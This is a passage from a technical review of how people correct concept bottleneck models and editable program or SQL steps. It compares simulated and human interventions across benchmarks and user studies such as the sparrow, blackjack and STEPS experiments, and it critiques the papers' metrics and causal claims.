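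The second task in *Measuring What Matters* uses a policy with the same aim. The model has to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each concept records whether that part of the board contains all nine digits. If the model isn't confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy, it leaves the board for a person, who can check a few of the concepts instead of the whole board. The score for concept i is

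ĉᵢ × (1 − ĉᵢ) × |h₁ − h₀| ÷ cost of checking i,

where h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities that the model would give to "valid" after the person enters 1 or 0. Applied to the earlier example with a and b, and leaving out the cost, the formula gives 0.005 for a and 0.102 for b. Checking b first is therefore the better choice unless it takes about 20 times as long.

The benchmark measures the benefit as

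work saved = share of boards settled automatically − average share of concepts checked.

This subtracts every check, whether or not it revealed a mistake. For an ordinary bottleneck model and clearly legible boards, the results were as follows:

| Checks allowed per unsettled board | Boards settled | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% |
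| Up to 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% |

More checks always settled more boards, but past some point they took more effort than they saved. Many boards stayed unsettled even when every concept was correct, because the predictor had not learned the rules of Sudoku exactly. It gave boards with exactly two broken constraints an average 0.89 probability of being valid.

The drop in the last row is partly a product of the formula. If a person checks all 27 concepts and the model's prediction is still uncertain, the formula counts those checks and then adds a full review of the board, even though anyone who has checked every row, column and block already knows whether the board is valid. These boards made up 11.5% of the total, so the double counting could account for up to 11.5 of the 14 percentage points subtracted in that row.

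When the handwriting was harder to read, the model settled only 58.8% of boards without help, and checks helped more. Work saved rose to 66.6% with up to three checks per board and was highest with a limit of eight. Developers can find a suitable limit in advance. A limit chosen on separate validation boards saved only about half a percentage point less work than the best limit on the test boards.

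### Decision trees and fixed orders

Concepts often matter in combination, and scoring them one at a time can miss this. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) approximates the predictor with a sum of small decision trees. For a given case, each tree follows one path through at most three yes-or-no concepts and adds an amount to each class's score. The method ranks the paths by how much the sizes of these amounts vary between classes, and the person checks all the concepts on the highest-ranked path together.

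They tested this on the usual bird photographs and on a version whose backgrounds change between training and testing. With the same linear predictor, the tree-based ranking raised accuracy much more than a ranking by the predictor's own weights. When they also replaced the predictor with the trees, seven paths on the changed backgrounds were enough to match the original model's accuracy after 30 interventions. But seven paths can contain up to 21 concepts, so this may reduce the number of checks much less than it appears to. Before any corrections, the trees were also about four percentage points less accurate than the original predictor.

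In a smaller test on news articles and restaurant reviews, three doctoral students labelled the concepts in misclassified texts. One review praised the food and service but complained about loud music, and the model predicted five stars instead of four. The model had relied too heavily on the concept "customer expectations", which the review did not mention. Only the tree-based ranking led to a correct rating, after a single intervention. The ranking by linear weights did worse than random choice in this test. Shen and colleagues did not test ranking by expected change, so it is unclear whether the tree-based ranking is better.

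Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite approach and use one fixed order for every case. They choose each concept in turn to maximise

I(cᵢ; y) − average of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over the concepts already chosen.

The first term rewards information about the answer y, and the second penalises overlap with earlier concepts. For example, after "yellow breast", "yellow belly" would probably rank lower than an equally informative concept about the beak. The model then learns one predictor for the first 8 concepts, another for the first 16, another for the first 24 and so on. A person who has corrected 16 concepts can therefore use a predictor that takes only those 16 values.

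On birds, this predictor was right 88.7% of the time after all 16 corrections, compared with 83.0% for the full predictor, which combined the same 16 corrections with 96 estimates. With 32 corrections, the figures were 98.5% and 91.9%. However, this predictor receives only corrected values and does not use the photograph, so its accuracy shows only how well 16 of these species-wide labels identify a species.

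The results on celebrity faces have a more serious problem. The task was to predict whether a face is labeled "attractive", and accuracy was almost perfect after three corrections. But the published order of concepts lists "attractive" itself first, so the first correction may have supplied the answer.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a good order makes the expected number of checks grow only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K. Suppose that each level of the order contains r times as many concepts as the one before, and that the chance of having to go as far as a given level shrinks by a factor γ each time. The expected cost is then proportional to

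1 + rγ + (rγ)² + …,

with one term per level. The number of levels grows with log K, so the cost does too if rγ is exactly 1. If rγ is below 1, the cost stays bounded, and if it is above 1, the cost grows as a power of K.

For levels that double in size, logarithmic growth requires γ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues estimated γ = 0.96 from the bird data, with a rather loose fit (R² = 0.48), and do not show that this value meets the condition. If 0.96 is the factor per doubling, growth is almost linear in K.

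They also prove an upper limit on the error, and they say this limit never rises with further corrections. The proof assumes that each correction adds information, but a correction removed information in the earlier example of two black-winged species.

A fixed order is easy to explain and to build into a form. But people then check the same concepts every time, even when the encoder got them right. On bird photographs, the encoder was right about 92% of the time on the first eight concepts, so someone who checked all eight would find an average of 0.6 mistakes per photo.

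### Reusing earlier corrections

Steinmann and colleagues add a memory so that a correction made for one image can be reused on others. The memory stores each correction with the vector that entered the encoder's last layer for the original image. If a new image's vector is close enough to a stored one, the system applies the stored correction automatically.

The memory was compared with fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the corrected cases. Both digit tasks involved classifying a handwritten digit as odd or even.

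| Test | Original model | With memory | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning did better in two of the three tests. The bird test was also favourable to the memory, because the stored corrections came from unaltered versions of the same photographs. The memory's practical advantages are that it takes effect without further training and that people can inspect it and delete mistaken corrections, which the system would otherwise repeat on every similar image.

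The memory can also help decide which cases a person should look at, by flagging images that resemble earlier mistakes. On birds, Steinmann and colleagues achieved 75.5% of the greatest possible improvement by correcting the cases it flagged, compared with 70.1% when they flagged cases by the model's confidence in its answer and 34.3% when they flagged cases at random. They then used expected change to choose concepts within the flagged cases. Correcting ten of the 28 concept groups achieved about 60% of the greatest possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing.

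### Experts who are sometimes wrong

The rules above assume that the person's answer is correct. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption. Their model has an extra option for each concept, which is to defer to a human expert, and the same option for the final answer. During training, the cost of each decision is

- 1 if the model gives its own value and is wrong, and 0 if it is right;
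- λ if it defers and the expert is right, and λ + 1 if the expert is wrong.

The model should defer to the expert when its chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than λ, which represents the value of the expert's time. If the model is wrong 30% of the time on some kind of image and the expert 20%, the model should defer at λ = 0.05 but not at λ = 0.15. To learn when to defer, the model needs training examples that include the expert's own answers, even the wrong ones.

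Models can't easily learn from a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother one. They prove that minimising the smoother loss also minimises the original, as long as the parts of the model that handle different concepts share no trainable parameters.

The penalty λ for deferring to the expert has to be realistic. In a test on artificial data with λ below 0.05, the model achieved perfect accuracy only because it left every final answer to the simulated expert.

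The training cost also treats all concepts as equally important. With the estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 from the earlier example, the model would defer more readily on a than on b because it is more likely to be wrong about a, even though a hardly affects the answer. Expected change, by contrast, accounts for the concept's importance but not the expert's reliability.

The robot benchmark shows how much the reliability of corrections matters. It compares perfect corrections with corrections from a simulated expert, who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and from a language model, which is right about 80% of the time overall. Without corrections, accuracy was 84.5%.

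| Source of corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All 7 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With perfect labels, one well-chosen correction worked almost as well as seven. With the simulated expert, one correction worked better than three or seven, probably because the later ones replaced some correct estimates with mistakes. Limiting the number of checks can therefore protect accuracy as well as save time.

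Corrections from the language model did not help, although it was about as accurate overall as the simulated expert. The encoder could not detect knees in these small pictures, so the selection rule selected knees most often, and the language model was right about knees only half the time. When the benchmark's developers replaced only its answers about knees with the expert's, accuracy with up to one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%. A model trained on this language model's answers with Pugnana and colleagues' training objective would gain nothing by asking it about knees, because it is no more accurate there than the encoder.

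## Experiments with people correcting concepts

Programs made nearly all the edits described so far. The few studies in which people made the edits report smaller and less certain gains.

### Skin lesions and blackjack

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two experiments. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs of skin lesions showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly. All participants could change a concept's value by moving a slider between 0 and 1, and the model then updated its diagnosis. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight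 the parts of a photograph that influenced the model.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. A model described the cards using concepts, such as whether the player held an ace worth 11, and recommended whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Some participants used an accurate model, and others used one that made more mistakes because Furby and colleagues had trained it on cards whose aces and sevens were drawn in a different style.

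Seven of the 12 experts edited at least one concept, and they made 93 edits between them. They got 55 of their 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), while the five who edited nothing got 39 of 50 right (78.0%).

Of the 52 blackjack players who could edit concepts, 23 did so, making 243 edits. The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a strategy guide.

| Model | Saliency maps | Players who edited | Players who could edit but didn't |
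|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No | 83.8% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | Yes | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Inaccurate | No | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Inaccurate | Yes | 86.6% | 83.5% |

When the model was inaccurate, editing was associated with better play, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.195), and each row covers only 13 people. Seeing the concepts had a clearer effect. Players who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 91.0% of the time with the accurate model and 81.4% with the inaccurate one, compared with 84.6% and 78.1% for players who saw only the recommended move.

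The edits often made the concept values more accurate, both for the skin images and for the inaccurate blackjack model. But the answers the models recomputed from the edited values were mostly no better than the originals, and they tended to get worse as people made more edits. The exception was the inaccurate blackjack model, whose answers improved or stayed about as good.

These experiments had so few participants that they could easily have missed a real benefit. The sliders may also have added noise, because it is unclear what a value of 0.6 means for a yes-or-no concept such as whether the dealer's card is worth 10.

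One passage in the paper also mistakenly compares how often players followed the two blackjack models with the shares of concepts the models got right, 99.8% and 96.4%. Their accuracy in choosing moves was 98.9% and 81.3%. Players agreed with the inaccurate model 74.6% of the time, which is about 7 percentage points below its accuracy in choosing moves. Using its concept accuracy makes the gap appear to be 22 points.

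### Emails and sparrows

A year later, a much larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), analysed the answers of 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided whether a photographed bird was a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the items were chosen so that the model was right about eight of them.

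Both models used six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds. A click switched a concept between present and absent, which avoided the ambiguity of a slider, but people could only reverse an estimate, not confirm it. If the encoder marked a striped chest as present with low confidence, a participant who was certain of it could not raise that confidence.

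Bogani and colleagues assigned people to one of four kinds of support:

| Support from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, all three groups that had help from the model did better than the unaided group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. In the sparrow task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. In both tasks, people who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than people who could only see them.

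About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). Among all those who could edit, accuracy on emails was 82% when they edited at least one concept and 83% when they edited none. On sparrows, it was 88% with an edit and 79% without.

Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to people's lower confidence with sparrows, which gave them more reason to use the model, and to the sparrow concepts being easier to judge. Another explanation, suggested by results in their supplement, is that correcting the email model's concepts could hardly have helped. When they gave the email predictor the true value of every concept, it classified 93% of 1,000 test emails correctly, compared with 92.3% with the encoder's estimates. The sparrow predictor improved from 81.4% to 100% on its 59 test images. However, the emails in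 the study included a higher share of the model's mistakes than the test set, so there may have been slightly more to gain there.

The sparrow encoder also made more mistakes for people to correct than the email encoder did. The precision and recall figures in the supplement imply that it got about 39% of concept values wrong on the test images, compared with about 10% for the email encoder. A simulation with perfect labels would therefore have predicted roughly what happened with emails, but a much larger gain than people achieved with sparrows.

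### Whether editing itself made the difference

The comparison of 88% with 79% is the best evidence that people's edits can help, but participants chose when to edit. Those who edited may have been more careful in general, and they may have edited when a photograph was easy to read.

Because people were randomly assigned, the group that couldn't edit can be used to check whether editing caused the difference. If editing caused all of it, the edited sparrow trials would have been only 79% accurate without editing, and the whole group would have scored about 79%. But the people who saw the same concepts and couldn't edit them scored 82%, which suggests that much of the difference comes from who edited and when. This is not conclusive, because the reported standard error is consistent with an effect of roughly six percentage points in either direction.

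When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy in the sparrow group with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049), but not the group that saw fixed concepts. The analysis also compares people who chose to edit with groups that were not selected in this way. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because leaving out people who never edited in the email study did not produce a comparable one.

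Their own estimates weaken this argument. In the email study, leaving out participants who made no edits raised the odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without support. In the sparrow study, it raised them from 1.98 to 2.69 times. The odds rose in the email study even though trials with an edit were no more accurate than those without one, as one would expect if people who edit are more careful.

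Among people who edited at least once, the odds of being right on sparrows were still 2.9 times as high on trials with an edit as on trials without one. The gap therefore isn't just a difference between people who edit and people who never do. However, the same person may edit mostly on the easier photographs. The instructions also asked people who agreed with the model's answer to adjust any concepts they disagreed with, so some edits recorded a judgement the person had already made. Researchers could settle the question by randomly switching the editing controls on or off for each photograph.

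Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants from the sparrow study. Of the 196 who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and only nine were in the group that could edit. This makes the comparison with the unsupported group less reliable than the one between the two groups that saw concepts.

### Trust and reliance

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often the experts agreed with the model. The experts agreed with its first diagnosis in 82% of the 88 cases where they edited nothing, and in 66% of the 32 cases they edited. Because the model was right about 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped people trust it by the right amount, and that people who did not edit trusted it too much. But the experts probably edited the cases where they already doubted the model, which would lower agreement in those cases even if editing had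 no effect on trust. The model may also have been right more often in the cases they did not edit.

In blackjack, players' agreement with the model rose during editing, from 77% for its first recommendation to 83% for its last. Players using the accurate model agreed with it more but did not play better, which Furby and colleagues see as a risk of over-trust. That model's original advice was almost always right, so the most likely explanation is that some edits made the advice worse and players followed it anyway.

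Furby and colleagues suspect that people with little expertise follow a model when they are unsure. A study of an AI dermatology tool is consistent with this, though it did not involve editing concepts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used the tool, which explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern.

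Concepts don't fully protect people from a wrong answer either. When the sparrow model was wrong, people who could edit its concepts were right 60% of the time. The published averages imply about 50% for people who saw fixed concepts and about 70% for people with no AI support. These differences were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that a list of concepts helps people catch the model's errors better than they would on their own.

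Bogani and colleagues also asked people directly about trust and found no significant difference in the overall scores. People who had edited concepts gave lower ratings to one of the eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. Their median rating was 4 out of 7 for sparrows, compared with 5 among people who saw only the model's answer. Finding errors in the concepts might have lowered their ratings.

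Visible errors can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong concepts on trials where the model's answer was right. People who couldn't edit the concepts appeared less likely to accept the answer when more of them were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), though neither trend was clear by itself.

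### People who are unsure

A radiologist looking at a blurred X-ray may not know whether there is a bone spur. Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when people who are unsure enter a probability instead of a yes or no. In the toy knee model, entering 0 for the spur lowered the probability of severe arthritis to 0.11. A radiologist who thinks there is a 30% chance of a spur can enter 0.3, which lowers the probability only to 0.23.

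Collins and colleagues first simulated uncertainty in a task that involved counting the ones among ten handwritten zeros and ones. They drew a random concept label between 1 − δ and 1 for each digit that was a one, and between 0 and δ for each zero. At δ = 0.4, for example, the average label for a one is 0.8. They also blended each digit's picture with one of the opposite digit to match the label. Models trained on definite labels benefited much less from edits as δ increased.

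Training on soft labels, which are probabilities instead of zeros and ones, made the models more robust. It helped even when the training labels were more or less uncertain than the edits. The labels still had to be fairly informative, because too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

Real doubts are harder to put into numbers. The people who originally labelled the bird photographs marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. It was also unclear which alternatives the doubt applied to. Someone who can't decide between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may still be certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every shape made the edits much less useful.

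Collins and colleagues therefore collected more detailed answers. They asked 89 people to describe two birds each, using bars to show how likely they thought each option was. The 4,984 answers covered all 28 groups of attributes. A program then entered these answers into concept embedding models, so the experiment tested how the models handle human judgements but not whether people notice a model's mistakes.

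The models performed poorly on these entries, and training on soft labels helped only partly. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, but others changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. This happened even with a selection rule that was given the true species and everyone's answers in advance and always picked the most helpful remaining concept.

People also tended to give probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones, perhaps because rounding to 0 or 100 takes less effort. They rarely chose "buff", a yellowish brown, even when it was appropriate. But Collins and colleagues judged the answers against averages for each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

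An interface that accepts only yes or no can't record how unsure a person is. In chest X-rays, Collins and colleagues found that entering 0 for an uncertain finding worked less well than entering a higher value, because with 0 the model couldn't distinguish an uncertain finding from an absent one. But giving probabilities takes people longer, and they could use that time to check another concept.

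A model that responds strongly to edits is also harmed more by wrong ones, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A developer who expects hesitant or hurried users may therefore prefer a model that treats their edits as evidence instead of as the truth.

### Clinical studies

Medical papers from 2026 still simulate the clinician's corrections. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a program replaced a cancer-imaging model's wrong concept estimates with true labels. This raised AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The program started with the wrong estimates already identified, and the paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

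In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues had two senior ophthalmologists and six in training diagnose tumours at the back of the eye with and without the model's ten strongest concepts, two months apart. They reported a 42% gain in accuracy with the concepts. But the study compared only these two conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the concepts and how much, if any, came from editing them. Furby and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because all its experts could edit the concepts.

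Editing concepts has helped in at least one setting where the user is the best judge of them. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents based on a profile of concepts. When users edited their profiles, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. People presumably know their own interests better than they know the features of a skin lesion.

### Why people gain less than simulations predict

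The gap is clearest in the sparrow task. The predictor would have been right every time if every concept had been correct, but people who could edit the concepts were right 83% of the time.

One reason is that people leave errors in place, while simulated experts correct every error they reach. People who could edit concepts changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 22% of the wrong email concepts. These averages include people who never edited. Among those who edited at least once, the rates work out to about half for sparrows and a third for emails.

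People also disagree with the labels. Two of the researchers independently judged the concepts in the study's items and agreed 90% of the time for sparrows but only 74% for emails. Participants changed 9% of the email concepts that already matched the dataset's labels. If the encoder was wrong about 10% of the time, as on the test emails, roughly four in five of the email concepts that participants changed had matched the labels. Language models had produced those labels from experts' examples, so the participants weren't necessarily mistaken.

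The concept names shown to participants can add to this disagreement. Bogani and colleagues reworded several concepts to make them easier to understand, so participants saw "crested head" where the encoder had learned from labels for "brown crown". A person who correctly reports that a bird has no crest could then switch off the encoder's correct estimate that its crown is brown.

Some edits are not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the person changed the concept only once and moved it close to 0 or 1, and counted the rest as exploration. By this rule, 45 of the experts' 93 edits and 160 of the players' 243 were exploratory. These figures may be too high, because the rule also counts a hesitant correction as exploration. Still, in about a quarter of their edits, the players returned the concept close to its original value, which suggests they were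 testing how the model would react. Exploration became less common as people grew used to the model, but in blackjack they continued to edit wrongly detected concepts at a steady rate.

Even a correct edit has little effect on the prediction if the predictor gives the concept a small weight. Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from the ones doctors consider important. Son, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm*, offer a way to check for this. They built an editable system for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina. For each finding, they calculated the ratio of the odds the system gives to a disease when the finding is present to the odds when it is absent. In the toy knee model, this ratio for a bone spur is e³, or about 20.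 Son, Shin and colleagues then compared the system's ratios with ones calculated from the judgements of 57 ophthalmologists. The two sets were broadly similar, but the ophthalmologists linked macular holes with the disease epiretinal membrane, and the system did not. A doctor who corrected "macular hole" might therefore expect the system to change its prediction for that disease when it would not.

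The predictor's training is another possible cause. Shin and colleagues had already found that even perfect corrections increased the error on images from the same skin dataset when the predictor had learned from estimated concepts. Furby and colleagues did not report a test with perfect corrections, which would have shown whether their model had the same problem.

Simulations also measure the accuracy of the model's revised answer, but in these studies the person makes the final decision. After editing the concepts, the experts still disagreed with the model's diagnosis in 11 of 32 cases. An edit can therefore correct the model's answer without changing the doctor's, and a doctor who notices an important feature while checking the concepts may reach the right diagnosis even if the model doesn't.

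## Experiments with editable programs and database queries

In the skin-lesion experiment, only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, because a learned predictor determined how much each concept counted. When the intermediate state is a program run by an exact interpreter, no learned weights come between the edit and the answer. Each step is a fixed function that passes its result to the next. Unlike a language model carrying out a plan, the interpreter can't skip a step.

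### One question traced to its answer

Yi and colleagues built a system that answers questions about pictures of simple solids. Suppose a picture shows a large grey cylinder, with a small red cube and a small brown sphere to its left and a large blue cube to its right. The question is "How many red things are left of the large cylinder?", and the right answer is 1.

The system's image network mistakes the brown sphere for a red one in its table, shown here in simplified form:

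| Object | Size | Colour | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | grey | cylinder | centre |
| 2 | small | red | cube | left |
| 3 | small | red (really brown) | sphere | left |
| 4 | large | blue | cube | right |

The question network writes a seven-step program, which the interpreter runs on the table:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
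| Keep the large ones | objects 1 and 4 |
| Keep the cylinders | object 1 |
| Take the only object remaining | object 1 |
| Find everything to its left | objects 2 and 3 |
| Keep the red ones | objects 2 and 3 |
| Count them | 2 |

If a person changes the sphere's colour to brown, the sixth step returns only object 2 and the answer becomes 1.

Now suppose the table is correct but the program searches to the right of the cylinder instead of the left. The fifth step returns the blue cube, the sixth returns nothing, and the answer is 0. Replacing "right" with "left" in the program changes the answer to 1.

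If both mistakes are present, fixing only the program changes the answer from 0 to 2, which is still wrong. If there had also been one red object on the right, the two mistakes would have cancelled out, and the original answer, 1, would have been correct. Fixing only the program would then have made the answer wrong, just as deleting only the false red light did in the driving example.

One experiment by Yi and colleagues comes close to correcting the whole table, though they did not ask people to make such edits. They trained the image network on pictures in which cubes had one set of colours and cylinders another, then tested it on pictures with the colours swapped. The network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour, an example of a wrongly grounded concept, and the system's accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 63.9%. With an image network trained on the ordinary pictures, accuracy on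 the swapped colours was 99.7%. The question network and the interpreter worked almost perfectly once the table was right, even though they had not been trained on the swapped colours.

### Programs that call learned models

Because a short table can't describe everything in an ordinary photograph, *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) has the language model GPT-3 write programs that can call other models. Some lines run fixed functions, such as cropping an image or counting boxes, while others call a trained object detector or a model that answers questions about images. The interpreter stores each line's result under a name so that later lines can use it.

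*Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier design in which each step of a program is a small neural network. Changing "find green" to "find red" changes which network runs, but what that network finds depends on its training.

A correct program can therefore still give a wrong answer. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that checks a photograph for a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program finds both objects, crops the image around each, uses a vision model to judge whether each is plastic, and returns "yes" if either is. The laptop was plastic, but the vision model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the program returned "no".

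This program needs no correction, but a person could overwrite the stored answer about the laptop, much like changing a cell in the table of solids, and the last line would then return "yes". Wan and colleagues retrained the vision models, which raised the probability of "yes" for this laptop to 0.99.

They also inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that the vision models caused most of the errors and very few programs were wrong. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi had found that wrong programs were the leading source of error on one of the same datasets, affecting 16% of the examples they inspected. Language models have since become much better at writing programs, so a person's time is now probably better spent checking the vision models' outputs.

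Gupta and Kembhavi also tested whether seeing the intermediate results helps a person improve the output. They reworded the original instructions, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance", and the language model wrote a new program from each one. This raised accuracy on image-editing tasks from 59.8% to 66.4%. The experiment didn't test direct edits to the program.

### STEPS: editing a query in plain English

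SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and a database executes it exactly. But many people who need data can't read SQL, let alone repair it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS that lets them edit a description of the query instead:

1. A trained model turns the user's question into an SQL query.
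2. Fixed rules split the query into clauses and translate each into an English sentence. The sentences appear as numbered steps, in the order in which the database will carry them out.
3. The user edits, adds or deletes steps.
4. STEPS translates the changed steps back into SQL and leaves the other clauses alone. Fixed rules handle simple changes, such as a different column name or number, and a trained model translates the rest.
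5. More rules combine the clauses into a query that the database can run.

Suppose a query lists students over 18, but the user wants those over 21. She changes the number in the step, and a fixed rule changes it in the query. If she adds "leave out anyone called Jordan", the trained model has to write a new clause.

The model can mistranslate an edited step even when the edit is correct. In one failure, the English step correctly described finding all categories of therapy whose total cost exceeded 1,000. The model produced a WHERE clause, which filters individual records, instead of a HAVING clause, which filters groups after the database has added up their costs. A category with two treatments costing 600 each totals 1,200 and belongs in the result, but the database would apply the WHERE clause as written and remove both treatments.

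The fifth stage can also lose an edit. If a query contains two sorting clauses, STEPS keeps only the first, so a new sorting step has no effect if the user adds it after the old one and doesn't delete the old one.

### Simulated users and real ones

Tian and colleagues first tested STEPS with a program in place of the user, which compared each generated query with the correct one and fixed every wrong step. They then ran a study with 24 people, of whom ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Each person used STEPS and two earlier systems, MISP and DIY, with ten minutes to complete eight tasks on each. In MISP, users answer yes-or-no questions about the query, and in DIY, they change parts of it through drop-down menus.

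| System | Accuracy with simulated user | Accuracy on tasks people completed | Correct answers out of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 64.4% | 57% | 1.7 |
| DIY | 64.7% | 68% | 3.5 |
| STEPS | 97.9% | 86% | 5.7 |

Without any corrections, the model that wrote the queries for the simulation was right 57.6% of the time.

The 86% figure excludes tasks that people skipped or ran out of time for. Counting all eight tasks, people using STEPS got about 71% right. Harder tasks don't explain the gap between real and simulated users. The study used equal numbers of tasks from four levels of difficulty, and giving those levels equal weight in the simulation lowers simulated accuracy only to about 97%.

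The simulated user had two advantages over real users. The wrong steps were already identified for it, whereas a person has to notice them. It also took its wording from the correct query, using the same rules and paraphrasing tool that Tian and colleagues had used to create training examples for the model that translates steps back into SQL. Its edits therefore resembled that model's training examples, while real users wrote in their own words. Some named a column that appeared in several tables without saying which table they meant.

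The simulated result depended on the translation model. When a different model wrote the initial queries, accuracy was 74.5% before correction, 78.8% with the fixed rules alone, and 98.1% with the rules and the translation model together. Most corrections therefore had to go through the translation model, which can mistranslate them.

The user study shows that STEPS was better than the two older systems, but not how much of the benefit came from editing, because no group saw the English steps without being able to change them. Participants could also see the SQL but not edit it, so the study can't show whether those who knew SQL would have done as well by correcting the query directly.

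### Editing data-cleaning scripts

*Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025) tested editable steps in a system that writes scripts for cleaning and combining tables. Thirty-eight university students each completed three tasks using three versions of the system. All three let people request changes in a chat or demonstrate them on the table. The first added only a written summary of the script, the second added editable steps in plain English, and the third also asked clarifying questions before writing the script.

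| Version | First script was wrong | Time to fix a wrong script | Total time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 57% | 4 min 6 s | about 6 min 20 s |
| Editable steps | 49% | 2 min 41 s | about 5 min 10 s |
| Editable steps and questions | 34% | 2 min 25 s | 3 min 30 s |

People fixed scripts faster when they could edit the steps, but the two conditions also explained the scripts differently. Fixed rules produced the steps and a language model wrote the summaries, and participants found the steps easier to understand. Part of the time saved may therefore have come from finding the mistake sooner. Participants did not rate editing the steps as significantly more effective than asking for a change in the chat.

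Clarifying questions saved more time per task than editable steps did, mainly because they prevented mistakes. Asking such a question is like giving the encoder better information instead of correcting its estimate of a concept afterward.

Edits also change the script less directly than in STEPS. When a user changes a step, a language model writes a new script based on the previous one, so an edit to one step could alter another. All participants using the two versions with editable steps eventually produced a correct script, but the tasks were fairly short, and the researchers told people when a script was wrong.

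### Checking queries written by a language model

People who know SQL can edit the query directly. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, randomly assigned 20 such people either to write queries by hand or to use a commercial system in which the language model GPT-4o wrote queries they could edit. Everyone had the same 12 tasks, with hints about which columns to use.

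The group with the language model spent 31% less time per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the group writing queries by hand. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one participant for whom the system timed out on 11 tasks. Without that participant, the language model group got 50% right. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the language model and 4.2 without.

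The system didn't record the model's first version of each query, so the study can't show how often people changed it or whether their changes helped. Being able to edit a query exactly was not enough to make the answers accurate. Of the 65 wrong answers in the language-model group, 34 came from queries that ran without an error and returned a plausible result. Among the few participants whose spoken comments could be analysed, satisfied remarks did not reliably indicate a right answer.

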